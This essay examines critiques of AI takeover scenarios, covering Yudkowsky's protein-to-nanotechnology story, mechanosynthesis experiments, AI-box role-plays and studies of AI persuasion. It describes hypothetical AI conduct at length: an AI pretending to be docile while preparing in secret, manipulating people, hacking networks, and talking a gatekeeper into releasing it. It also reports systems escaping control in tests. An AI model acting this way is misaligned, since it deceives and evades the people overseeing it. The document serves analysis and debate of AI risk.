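# The "magic step" objection to AI takeover stories and how scenario writers responded

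## What is the "magic step" objection, and which stories drew it?

The "magic step" objection to stories about AI catastrophe is that the outcome depends at some point on a capability or event the storyteller has not justified, such as tiny machines that copy themselves without limit or an AI that can talk anyone into anything. A few critics use the word "magic", while others describe gaps in the story or a missing mechanism.

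In AI takeover stories, AI systems gain control of the future against human wishes, whether or not people die. The stories usually begin with a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. They also assume it is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers or users intended. Many people dispute one or both premises, but a reader who accepts them may still ask how a program on a computer comes to control, or destroy, the world outside it.

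### The protein story

The answer that critics attack most often comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He published it as part of a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). A draft of the chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, carries the date 31 August 2006. The story has five steps:

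1. The AI learns to design proteins. It can write DNA sequences whose protein products fold into shapes that do particular chemical jobs.
2. It emails the sequences to commercial laboratories, which make the molecules and ship them by courier.
3. It finds one person on the internet whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the vials.
4. The mixed proteins form a crude machine in liquid, something like a ribosome (the part of a cell that assembles proteins). It takes instructions from outside, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker.
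5. That machine builds a better one, which builds a better one again, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology: machines that build objects, including copies of themselves, by placing atoms or molecules.

Yudkowsky guessed that all this might take about a week once the AI could solve the protein problem. He reasoned that physics allows a mind a million times faster than a human brain, which would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds. To answer the usual objection that such a mind would still have to wait for slow human hands, he asked readers to imagine a human civilisation locked in a box, able to touch the outside world only through mechanical arms that move at microns per second. Its people would put all their ingenuity into getting faster arms. Molecular machines are the obvious candidate, because molecules react in tiny fractions of a second and atoms are a ready supply of identical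 parts. The engineer Eric Drexler had already analysed designs for manipulators that would perform more than a million operations a second.

In 2008, Yudkowsky presented the story only as "one imaginable fast pathway" and said that he did not know the shortest one. He opened by warning that every detail added to a story like his makes the whole less probable, though people often find the detailed version more believable. He also used the word "magic" himself, writing that a superintelligence has magic in the sense that a wolf cannot understand how a gun works. He wanted AI designers to assume an opponent with absolute power because the assumption exposes bad designs, much as an engineer might test a bridge with loads heavier than it will carry. The story does not have to be likely to serve that purpose.

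Yudkowsky was thinking about nanotechnology before this plot. According to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, he forecast in 1999 that a nanotechnology catastrophe would come between 2003 and 2015, put the chance of human extinction from nanotechnology at 70% or more, and urged people to hurry to build a friendly AI that could prevent it. By 2008, he was describing an unfriendly AI that used nanotechnology.

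Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-edited the 2008 volume, reprinted the five steps in *Superintelligence* (2014) and made them part of a longer story. His AI improves itself far beyond its makers, prepares in secret while pretending to be docile, and then strikes. It might first spread a self-copying weapon across the globe at a concentration too low to detect. At a set time, nanofactories making nerve gas, or mosquito-like robots, would emerge from every square metre of the Earth. The co-ordinated killing is Bostrom's addition to the story in Yudkowsky's chapter, where the AI moved too fast for anyone to react.

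Bostrom argued that only the protein design and the final progression to advanced nanotechnology call for superhuman ability, and that ordinary human intelligence would do for the rest. He told readers not to fixate on details that were "intended for illustration only", and said that a concrete scenario could at best set a lower bound on how quickly and efficiently a superintelligence might achieve its goals. He also mentioned more ordinary routes (hijacking politics, manipulating markets, hacking weapons) but remarked that they might be needlessly slow.

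In 2022 Yudkowsky told the story again, as point 2 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", an essay that sets out reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. The nanomachines are now "diamondoid bacteria" that live on sunlight and the elements of the air, ride the jet stream around the world, hide in human blood and kill on a timer. Strictly, diamondoids are a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons with diamond's structure, but nanotechnology advocates use the word for any very stiff nanoscale material. Yudkowsky presents this as his lower-bound model, meaning that the AI's real method would be at least as good. He also says detailed analysis already shows that the necessary nanotechnology is physically attainable, which is a much stronger claim than "imaginable". A lower bound has to be something that could really happen, so an error here would harm the argument more than an error in an illustration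 would.

He also took a jab at earlier critics, who used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding. He noted that people ask this less since AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. The jab is fair about prediction, but his first step also requires the AI to design new proteins that work together as a machine.

The ending has drawn a separate objection. Yudkowsky writes that losing to such an AI would look at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. The research group AI Impacts replied that if this happened to a society like the present one, the AI would probably doom itself as well. This is a good objection if the AI still depends on people to run power stations and make chips, but a weaker one if it already owns machines able to build anything. The nanotechnology in the story is therefore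 both the weapon and the replacement for the human economy, and a writer who removes it has to find another way to provide both.

### The AI that can persuade anyone

The second disputed device is instant persuasion. In the protein story, the AI only has to persuade one person to mix some vials, and that person need not know what they are for. Bostrom observed that people fall for this sort of thing every day.

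Elsewhere he asked readers to accept much more. One of the superpowers he gave a superintelligence is "social manipulation", which would let an AI confined to an isolated computer persuade its keepers to connect it to the internet, or persuade whole states to adopt a course of action. *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 reading-group summary of the book, says that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. In "AGI Ruin" Yudkowsky goes further in one respect, treating any two-way channel to humans as enough to make an AI deadly if it is clever enough to handle them as manipulable machinery.

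Critics questioned this larger power. One critic, writing for fellow effective altruists in 2022, pointed out that Napoleon and Genghis Khan won followers through personal presence, oratory and a record of success, and asked how an AI would inspire the same loyalty by text or video. The critic added that an AI relying on bribes would be vulnerable to any government that froze its accounts. The critic also asked where the AI's social skill would come from, since humans learn it over years of dealing with other people and many clever people never learn it, yet takeover stories often define the AI as having it.

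The economics blogger Noah Smith (2023), in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, argued instead that cults, despots and online trolls already persuade people to do destructive things. If someone would release a bioweapon for money, he reasoned, a human zealot will sooner or later offer the money, so the remedy is to secure the weapons. He also thought a rogue chatbot would get few chances, because institutions would be on guard after the first smaller harm it caused. Both arguments assume a helper who knows, or could guess, what the request is for. The person with the vials in Yudkowsky's story doesn't know and couldn't guess. Bostrom's observation about everyday gullibility seems to hold in that case, but it cannot support a story in which the AI talks its way past everyone.

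### Impossible, too slow, or left out

Critics of these stories have made at least three different complaints, and an answer to one can leave the others standing.

Some critics doubt that physics allows the step at all. An early example is *For FAI*, a June 2013 post on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded ("FAI" is friendly AI, roughly what people now call aligned AI). Its author had worked in materials science and doubted that only a lack of intelligence stopped people from making a nanoassembler out of a few bottles from a chemical supplier. Moving individual atoms means overcoming large binding energies, and the equations that govern them become very hard to solve as particles are added. The post compares the task to building a chosen Lego structure by shaking a big bin of bricks while blindfolded. It argues that the step may be impossible, and that nobody telling the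 story had dealt with the difficulty.

Commenters on the post raised the best evidence for the other side. Living cells are molecular machines that copy themselves, so some version of the technology plainly exists. A biologist answered that cells also show its limits, since they build from a few dozen standard parts, in water, with errors at every stage, and use a great deal of energy just to maintain themselves. Another commenter replied that nobody would have worked out the limits of a jet by studying birds. Neither side could settle the question by analogy, because the existence of bacteria does not show whether much harder and faster machines are possible.

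A different complaint is that the step is possible but would take far too long. A commenter on the same post attributed roughly this view to Richard Jones, a physicist and critic of Drexler's designs: such nanotechnology could exist in theory, but developing it would be very difficult. The effective altruist critic of 2022 argued in detail that it would take too long, because new technology needs precision factories, special materials, rounds of testing and know-how that people gain only by doing the work. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first design to production at scale, and chip factories take years and billions of dollars to build. An AI designing a lethal artificial bacterium would have to test it on living things for it to work the first time. On this view, even a nascent superintelligent system would need years to build a nanofactory and would struggle to do so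 in secret.

Yudkowsky's box argument was meant to answer this objection. It does so for the end of the story, where machines build machines at molecular speed, but it is weaker for the beginning. The laboratories he describes advertised a 72-hour turnaround, which allows about two orders in a week. The design must therefore work almost at once, and the real disagreement is over whether thought can replace nearly all the experiments. In "AGI Ruin" he points to AlphaZero, a program that passed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. The 2022 critic answered that Go has fixed rules and a program can supply its own opponents, whereas a scientist cannot do research against itself. An AI can certainly think faster than people, but how far it can skip the experiments is harder to say, and examples from board games won't settle the question.

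The last complaint is that the story leaves the step out. This was the most common complaint in early 2023, after ChatGPT had brought a new audience to the subject. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working at OpenAI, said the causal story from a GPT-5 training run to his children's deaths had "a few too many gaps" for him to fill. Michael Shermer, a writer and professional sceptic, said he had read the literature and could not see a pathway from AI to extinction. Smith wrote that there was "no plausible mechanism".

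The three people who made these similar remarks held different views. Smith was talking about large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and he granted that some future general AI might kill everyone. His argument depended on language models only producing text, and only when a person asks. That no longer holds, because developers now run them as agents that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves. In a later essay, *My thoughts on AI safety*, he was still not very afraid that superintelligence would destroy humanity, but said that something else about AI scared him.

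In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, from March 2023, Aaronson describes the standard doom story as one that ends with self-replicating nanobots turning everyone to goo, but he spends almost no time on the nanobots. He doubts the story mainly because he thinks great intelligence is harder to combine with a mindless aim, such as making paperclips, than Yudkowsky supposes. Even a perfect account of the chemistry would not answer that argument. He estimated a chance of around 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal part in human extinction.

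The computer scientist Cal Newport finds the missing step earlier in the story, in how the superintelligence comes to exist. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he calls the labs' claim that their models will program better versions of themselves a "rhetorical crutch" for discussing science fiction without the technical details.

A writer can answer the charge that a step is missing by describing that step, but as Yudkowsky warned in 2008, adding detail makes the whole story less probable. It also gives critics something specific to attack, such as a chemical or a timetable.

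### Doubts among people who feared AI

*For FAI* accepts that an AI smarter than humans could take control of the Earth by "less magical means", such as rigging elections, making friends, manipulating people and killing enemies. Its complaint is largely about credibility. Talk of nanomachines with the physics "swept under the rug" set off the author's crackpot alarm and made it embarrassing to show the literature to colleagues. The whole subject would have looked like science fiction if the author had read about the chain from smart computer to nanobots before coming to trust the site's other writing. The post also suggests that physicists were just the people the movement needed to attract.

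Some commenters agreed that the detail was unnecessary and invited ridicule. One had always taken nanotechnology as one example among a dozen technologies that an AI might invent or repurpose, any of which would work. Another thought that conventional methods were possible but that a superintelligence probably wouldn't choose them.

In 2014, MIRI looked for alternatives. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, a LessWrong post, quoted the five steps as the "classic" story and asked what an AI might do if it could not solve protein folding and had no laboratory to write to. The post requested routes that ordinary scientists would find plausible with the technology of the next 15 years, and asked contributors to limit their use of advanced nanotechnology. It argued that such routes would help with preparation and that concrete pictures of doom would probably motivate people better than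 abstract arguments.

Not everyone accepted the second reason. One commenter called the post a request for scary stories and said a serious analysis would begin with a couple of pages on the available technology, the AI's needs for energy and computing, and its motives. Without them, the commenter said, it was "an underpants gnomes kind of a story", after the *South Park* gnomes whose business plan has a blank between collecting underpants and making a profit. Another jokingly proposed a version set in 1920, in which an AI conquers the world by doing arithmetic over the telephone. The point is that a spreadsheet would also have looked like an overwhelming advantage in 1920, but by the time anyone can build the AI, everyone else may have the spreadsheet.

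Other replies did what the post had asked. In the most detailed one, the AI starts with a published security flaw, searches each captured computer for passwords and signing keys, and reaches a developer's machine at a large software company. From there it sends out a poisoned update, and it eventually runs factory robots. The scenario involves no exotic technology. But a commenter in the discussion of computer attacks soon raised a new difficulty, using the example of Stuxnet, the computer worm that allegedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. The commenter wrote that taking over the nuclear programme to build and launch weapons would have been a very different task from breaking the centrifuges.

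## Could an AI quickly build diamondoid nanomachines?

In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal (2023), a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym, examined Yudkowsky's "diamondoid bacteria" in detail. titotal found no results for the phrase on Google Scholar, and Yudkowsky seems to have coined it in 2021. But there was a small research field behind it, diamondoid mechanosynthesis, and titotal wanted to know how far that field had got and what had stopped it.

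Chemists normally make a compound by mixing ingredients in a liquid or gas, where the molecules collide at random. In mechanosynthesis, a machine holds a few reactive atoms on the end of a tool, presses them against a chosen spot until a bond forms, and pulls the tool away. By repeating this many times, the machine might build an object with every atom in its intended place. Drexler set out the engineering case in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. In *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, Jacob (2024) judged that the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, even if the machines would be slower or weaker than Drexler suggests. But Jacob found only a handful of relevant experiments.

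Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle began the main attempt to build such a machine in 2000. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes their goal as a factory, perhaps small enough to fit on a desk, that makes diamondoid products from a simple gas such as propane or acetylene. The factory itself would be built from the same kind of parts it makes. The plan had four stages: get the basic chemistry to work on diamond, assemble complex structures under computer control, run huge numbers of assembly lines in parallel, and build the factory. According to titotal, the group expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

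The project never came close to meeting those dates, but it also never had much money. The Collaboration valued its donated time and equipment at about $0.2 million a year until 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010, and thought $1 million to $5 million a year would be ideal.

Even a finished nanofactory would have to meet much easier requirements than Yudkowsky's bacterium. It would get electricity and cooling from outside, and its tools would probably work in an ultra-high vacuum, whereas the bacterium has to copy itself in the open, using sunlight and air.

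### Placing two carbon atoms on diamond

One small step in the Collaboration's research is putting a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, which titotal uses to show what the work involves. A tool this small has to form a chemical bond with whatever it carries, so it can't simply let go the way a hand lets go of a brick. titotal compares the job to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each one, gluing the brick to the wall and then ripping your hand free.

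The tool is a cluster of carbon cages with two silicon or two germanium atoms at its tip, which hold the carbon pair. Carbon usually bonds less strongly to silicon or germanium than to other carbon, so the designers hoped the pair would stay on the diamond when the tool withdrew.

A patent from the project, *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture*, gives the simulation results. Breaking a strong chemical bond takes a few electronvolts (eV). Getting the carbon onto the surface is easy, because bonding releases about 3.5 eV with the silicon tool and 3.7 eV with the germanium one. The difficulty comes when the tool withdraws. Leaving the carbon behind takes about 5.4 eV with silicon and 4.4 eV with germanium (titotal's round figure is 5 eV). A machine can supply that much energy by pulling, but pulling doesn't determine which bonds break, and taking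 the carbon away again requires less energy than leaving it.

The project's researchers simulated five withdrawals with each tool. The carbon came away with the silicon tool all five times and with the germanium tool four times. The patent calls one success in five good enough for an early demonstration but inefficient for manufacturing, though five runs are too few to give a reliable rate.

The same simulations showed other problems. Two loaded tools that touch can fuse, or one can strip hydrogen from the other, which happens readily at room temperature and ruins the tool. A factory with millions of tools would have to keep them all apart. Heat also makes the carbon pair on the germanium tool wobble by up to about 0.46 ångströms (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre), and an error of about 0.54 ångströms could put the pair in the wrong place. The patent describes this accuracy as "only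 marginally adequate".

A later paper, *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III* (2006), reported more encouraging results. It simulated the withdrawal step by step and found that the germanium tool worked at room temperature, while the silicon tool worked only when cooled to 80 kelvin (about −193 °C). In the simulation, the germanium tool could also place a third carbon pair in the gap between two others. The calculations took more than 100,000 hours of processor time, according to *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*, a note from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology. titotal found it odd that the atoms ended up in the higher-energy arrangement every time, but admitted not knowing enough about the method to judge. One reader suggested that atomic vibration, which the simpler calculation left out, might favour that arrangement.

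### Moriarty's ten months with diamond

The only experimental team to join the Collaboration was led by Philip Moriarty, a University of Nottingham physicist who had criticised the whole scheme in a 2004 debate. In August 2008, the Nanofactory Collaboration (2008) announced that he had won a five-year, £1.53 million British research grant to attempt the first diamond mechanosynthesis experiments.

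Moriarty told titotal that his team gave up on diamond after ten months, having obtained only a few blurred images of the surface. Without a clear image, they could not have told whether a carbon pair had landed in the right place. The team used an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a very fine tip. When a tip loses its shape on silicon, the operator can often restore it with a voltage pulse or a gentle push into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces were also difficult to prepare, whereas silicon needs little more than heating to about 1,200 °C and cooling.

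The team switched to silicon and did much better. They used mechanical force to flip pairs of silicon atoms back and forth, but did not add any atoms to the surface. In 2013, Moriarty was still telling a Foresight Institute audience that diamond surfaces were very hard to create and image.

Moriarty praised Drexler, calling his central concept of using mechanical force to do chemistry on single atoms "demonstrably valid", according to Foresight Institute's *Mechanical manipulation of silicon dimers on a silicon surface*. He also thought that the chemist Richard Smalley, Drexler's best-known opponent, had misunderstood how mechanosynthesis would work. But in an interview quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he said he had never seen why anyone expected the method to extend to practically every element.

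titotal concluded that the field was "fairly dead" and had barely reached the first stage of its plan. At the current rate of research, titotal guessed, nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. Moriarty agreed that Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off. He pointed out that nobody had yet used a microscope probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure, and said that routinely picking up an atom and putting it down again was much harder than pushing one across a surface.

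### What the laboratories had achieved by 2026

Research on mechanosynthesis was more active than it looked. When titotal's post appeared, one reader had already heard of two or three private companies working on it. One company in the field, CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, has since published several results. It has funding from the Canadian government and a banknote printer, and Freitas and Merkle are among the co-authors of its papers.

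CBN avoided the problem with tips by inverting the scanning tunnelling microscope. The microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface and makes an image from the tiny current between them. CBN's scientists instead scatter tall, cage-shaped molecules on a silicon wafer and hold a flat silicon chip above them. Each molecule is a probe that images the chip and can also react with it. The scientists know the structure of every molecule because they made it by ordinary chemistry, and when one is used up they move to another. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, used this method to pull single hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface.

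*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes using inverted-mode STM to add carbon. At 4 kelvin, the team removed two hydrogen atoms from hydrogen-covered silicon to make a reactive site. They took a protective iodine atom off the tool, then switched off the voltage so that only mechanical force would drive the reaction. They moved the chip towards the tool and back repeatedly, going 50 picometres closer each time (less than half the length of the carbon pair), until the image showed that the tool had changed.

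The carbon pair ended up in the right place in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team drew an X with nine pairs. Adding a second pair to one already on the surface, which created a new carbon–carbon bond and a chain of four atoms, worked in 45 of 49 attempts. Building another such chain right next to the first worked in 27 of 32.

These tools hold their carbon with a germanium atom, much like the tool in the old simulations. The germanium–carbon bond and the new silicon–carbon bond should be almost equally strong, but the germanium bond nearly always broke first. This doesn't prove the disputed 2006 simulation right, because the carbon moves to a lower-energy position on the prepared silicon surface, whereas on diamond it would have to move to a higher one. But it does mean that comparing bond energies, as titotal did, can be a poor way to predict what the atoms will do.

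Carbon was harder to place on bare silicon. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) left carbon there in only 107 of 197 attempts, and the tool often tore out a silicon atom instead. They could plan only about five steps in a row. They then designed a tool for removing silicon by replacing the original tool's germanium atom with carbon and shortening its legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts and never left carbon behind.

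So the first stage of the old plan now works, but only on silicon; none of these experiments built anything on diamond. *Mechanosynthesis*, an article explaining the results, notes that the longest carbon chain had four atoms and was not a diamond lattice. The largest pattern contained 18 carbon atoms, whereas the Nanofactory Collaboration expects a medical nanorobot to need many billions.

Error rates also matter far more in long sequences. The four steps that Cowie and colleagues used to build their two chains have success rates between 84% and 97%. If the failures are independent, the whole sequence should work about 70% of the time. With a 95% success rate per step, a sequence of 100 steps would work less than 1% of the time unless the machine could correct its mistakes. Blue and colleagues took a first step toward correcting errors by removing stray silicon atoms, but a factory would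 need to correct errors automatically and on a vast scale.

These results weaken titotal's 60-year estimate, which assumed that research would continue at its 2023 pace. They aren't a good basis for a new estimate, because most of the work lies in the later stages.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Yudkowsky's story depends on how fast a superintelligence could work, not how fast people work, and titotal thought that experiments would slow the superintelligence down badly.

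Nobody can solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for large groups of atoms, so researchers use approximations, and even those can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. Laboratory researchers also have to order parts, prepare samples, repair equipment and work out why the last experiment failed. Moriarty's ten months are a good example, since nobody had predicted from calculations about the tool that the surface would be so hard to see. titotal accepted that machine learning could speed up some calculations and help to prepare microscope tips, but in 2023 its main benefits to titotal's research were faster coding and help with bureaucratic applications. AI systems can do much more now, but they still have to wait for samples and parts.

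titotal also saw a dilemma for an AI working in secret. If it relies on human laboratory staff, it has to work at human speed. If it wants to do without them, it first needs a specialised automated laboratory, which people would have to build and which would probably take more than a few years.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that titotal was answering the wrong question. He agreed that ordinary human science probably wouldn't produce this technology within our lifetimes. He wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years, and he expected that many to exist by 2030. Any guess at how many ideas, simulations and experiments the job requires could be many times too high or too low. But a million superintelligences could supply far more of all three than humanity has so far, so he thought it plausible that they would supply enough. He put the chance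 of some very powerful nanofactory-like machine at about 50%, and the chance that it would be diamondoid at about 5%.

A superintelligence might need relatively few experiments for other reasons too. It could get more information out of published data, choose each test more carefully and prefer designs that would still work if its simulations were slightly wrong. It could also run many tests at once. One reader of titotal's post remarked that a few weeks on a supercomputer is not long for a patient AI. Kokotajlo added that people in the nineteenth century could have predicted many later inventions without knowing how to build them. On this view, Yudkowsky's failure to find a working design is very little evidence against nanotechnology.

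CBN's experiments were a small test of how far theory can go, and the results were mixed. Blue and colleagues correctly predicted from the bond energies that replacing their tool's germanium atom with carbon would make it better at removing silicon. But in the original germanium tool, the two competing bonds were so close in strength that calculations could not predict which would break. If researchers still need experiments to settle the behaviour of one or two bonds, it seems hard to design a complete self-copying machine that works on the first attempt from theory alone. A superintelligence would have better theory, but nobody knows how much better.

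titotal was not persuaded by Kokotajlo's numbers and thought that a million superintelligences with different goals would probably betray one another. The two did agree on one important point. Both gave at least a 95% chance that some self-replicating machine more impressive than existing microbes is possible in principle. They disagreed about diamondoid, which Kokotajlo thought about 80% likely to be possible and titotal no more than 10%. Kokotajlo admitted that his figure of 50% for the nanofactory was a guess, and said that titotal was guessing too.

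Kokotajlo also answered the dilemma about laboratories. He said the AIs need not work in secret, and that with the help of an obedient human nation they could build an automated laboratory in a year or two, which would make the work much faster. But titotal asked why none of those people would warn the rest of the world, and why AIs that could control people's minds would need nanotechnology at all. As a criticism of the plot, this seems right to me. AIs that already command a country have gained enormous power by some other means, so nanotechnology might help them keep or extend that power but doesn't explain how they got it.

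### Would it have to be diamond?

In November 2023, Yudkowsky commented under titotal's post that he now mostly spoke of "covalently bonded" bacteria. He wrote that the word "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of a known way to build diamond lattices atom by atom.

The new phrase is confusing because ordinary bacteria contain covalent bonds too. A protein is a chain of amino acids joined by strong covalent bonds. Much weaker attractions mostly hold the chain in its folded shape, which is why cooking an egg unfolds its proteins. Some proteins also have covalent links between different parts of the chain. Still, most proteins are soft and easily disrupted compared with diamond, where covalent bonds run in every direction. Yudkowsky presumably meant a dense network like diamond's.

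Making everything stiffer has a drawback, however. Enzymes, the proteins that drive chemical reactions in cells, have to change shape to grip a molecule, alter it and let it go, so they need some bonds that give way easily. A commenter called Muireall explained to titotal that stiffness has a different advantage, which is that a rigid machine can put a part in exactly the right place every time. In a softer machine, parts drift and steps sometimes fail, so the system needs ways to repair and recycle its parts. The designer is then making something much like a living cell, which may not be an easier job.

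Another critic, writing on LessWrong in 2023, extended this point into a wider argument against "grey goo", the old name for self-copying machines that consume everything around them. Very small parts stick together unless there is liquid between them, and water is by far the best liquid for this. But building diamond needs a high vacuum and highly reactive ingredients that would destroy enzymes. A microscopic machine would struggle to maintain a vacuum while moving food in and waste out. If it gave up the vacuum and used enzymes, it would also need the machinery that makes them, and would then be a living cell with mechanical arms that added little. The critic also asked how a machine with a diamond shell could divide, since it could not take the shell apart at low temperatures.

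Some readers thought the critic had dismissed each design too quickly. One asked what was wrong with the simulated carbon-placing tools, which don't resemble enzymes. Another complained that the critic considered changing only one feature of a cell at a time, when a good designer might change several together. For example, electricity or moving parts could carry power into a vacuum chamber without letting molecules through. The same reader suggested using biology to grow and copy things cheaply, and dry machines to make what biology can't.

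The argument against grey goo is convincing for a tiny diamond machine that needs only air and sunlight, which is what Yudkowsky described. It is much less convincing for a nanofactory in a sealed chamber with its own power supply, because most of the difficulties come from fitting the whole factory inside something the size of a microbe.

Other defenders of Yudkowsky gave up diamond altogether. One LessWrong commenter took "diamondoid bacteria" as shorthand for engineered organisms that could use materials natural organisms don't, such as carbon nanotubes. This version has a much better starting point, because bacteria already copy themselves, and an *E. coli* population can double in 20 minutes with plenty of food.

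But in the original story, nanotechnology had to replace the human economy as well as copy itself. An organism that could only grow and make chemicals would not supply computer chips or power stations.

Biological engineering has made progress. David Baker won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer, and two of the scientists behind AlphaFold shared the rest. In June 2026, *MNT Weekly Delta*, an unsigned news digest, reported that a company had formed to develop small designed proteins that act on an important family of cell receptors. It also described new rules for folding DNA into shapes faster and with fewer failures. titotal had been impressed by earlier DNA work, including tiny boxes and flasks and a device that targeted tumours in mice.

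Designing a protein to fit one receptor is a much smaller task than designing the programmable protein machine in Yudkowsky's story. titotal also doubted that such a machine would help much in building the harder machines that come next. A computer-controlled microscope can already hold a tool far more steadily than a wobbling protein could, and the protein would still have to stop the reactive tools from sticking to each other.

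## Could an AI persuade or hack its way to power?

An AI that can't build its own machines has to work through people and the computers they already own. In takeover stories, it does this in three ways. An AI locked in an isolated computer talks its guard into releasing it, which only has to work once, on one person. An AI with access to the public persuades so many people that a society stops resisting, and then has to keep them persuaded while they also hear from everyone else. Or an AI breaks into computer networks to get money, computing power and control of equipment. It might not need to persuade anyone, but it has to keep what it takes after the owners notice.

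### The AI-box role-plays

In 2002, Yudkowsky tested the scene with the guard by acting it out. Some people proposed keeping a dangerous AI in sealed hardware, where it could only exchange text with its programmers, who could always refuse to let it out. Yudkowsky thought an AI much smarter than a human would make the programmers want to let it out. When people said nothing anyone typed could change their minds, he offered to play the AI while they played the gatekeeper.

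Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI trying to persuade its gatekeeper to release it. His opponents were Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, and each game ran for at least two hours in a private chat channel. He promised to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if he failed to persuade them. Both men let him out. *AI-Box Experiment*, a short online history, counts five such games, of which the AI player won three.

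After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down the rules. The AI player may use any argument but may not offer real money or make real threats. It wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly chooses to release the AI. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, but has to keep talking until time is up. Neither player may reveal the conversation unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because people who read a winning argument would insist that it could never have worked on them.

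Secrecy prevents that, but it also prevents anyone from finding out why the gatekeepers gave in, and whether the winning argument might work on a real guard or only in the game. Some of the rules help the AI player. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can say at once that the week has passed, and the gatekeeper can't go to friends for advice. If the gatekeeper tests the AI's supposed cure for cancer, the AI player decides whether it worked. A determined player could also be so unpleasant that the gatekeeper gives in just to end the conversation, whereas a real guard could walk away. In other ways the AI player's job is harder than a real AI's, because bribes and tricks don't count and the player is only human. Without the transcripts, nobody can work out whether the game is easier or harder for the AI player overall than a real escape would be for an AI.

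Five games is also a very small sample. Three wins in five would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the sample were fair. It probably wasn't, because Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who favoured boxing an AI and said they couldn't imagine it persuading them.

Later games by other people had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported two victories and proposed changes to Yudkowsky's rules. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a gatekeeper's account of losing. But in the game described in *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the gatekeeper was uninterested. One commenter there recommended deciding beforehand to refuse every offer, which would mean being bored for two hours.

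Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems about right. The games refute the claim he was arguing against, that no gatekeeper could ever give in. They don't show how often a trained guard with colleagues to consult and a great deal to lose would give in.

The scene is also dated. Developers now routinely connect AI systems to the internet, and a guard's refusal matters little if a system can get out without permission, as some have during tests. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) describes a system, trained to look for security flaws, that escaped human control and hacked another company on its own. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means.

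### How well AI persuades people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence on persuasion. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a persuader. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. For comparison, other participants chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

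The human persuaders had strong reasons to try hard. The best of them could win £1,000, and the 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, also earned a bonus for each conversation. The debaters chose the policy positions themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The AI still did better than every group:

| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's position (points) |
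|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Returning elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

None of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

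The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, the number of claims was a good predictor of how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

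This is impressive, but it's a different ability from the one in the guard story, where the AI finds the exact words that will win over a particular person. Argyle et al. (2025) found little evidence that tailoring a message to its reader, or letting the reader discuss it with the AI, worked much better than a single generic message. A superintelligence might discover new methods of persuasion, but these experiments don't show early signs of such methods.

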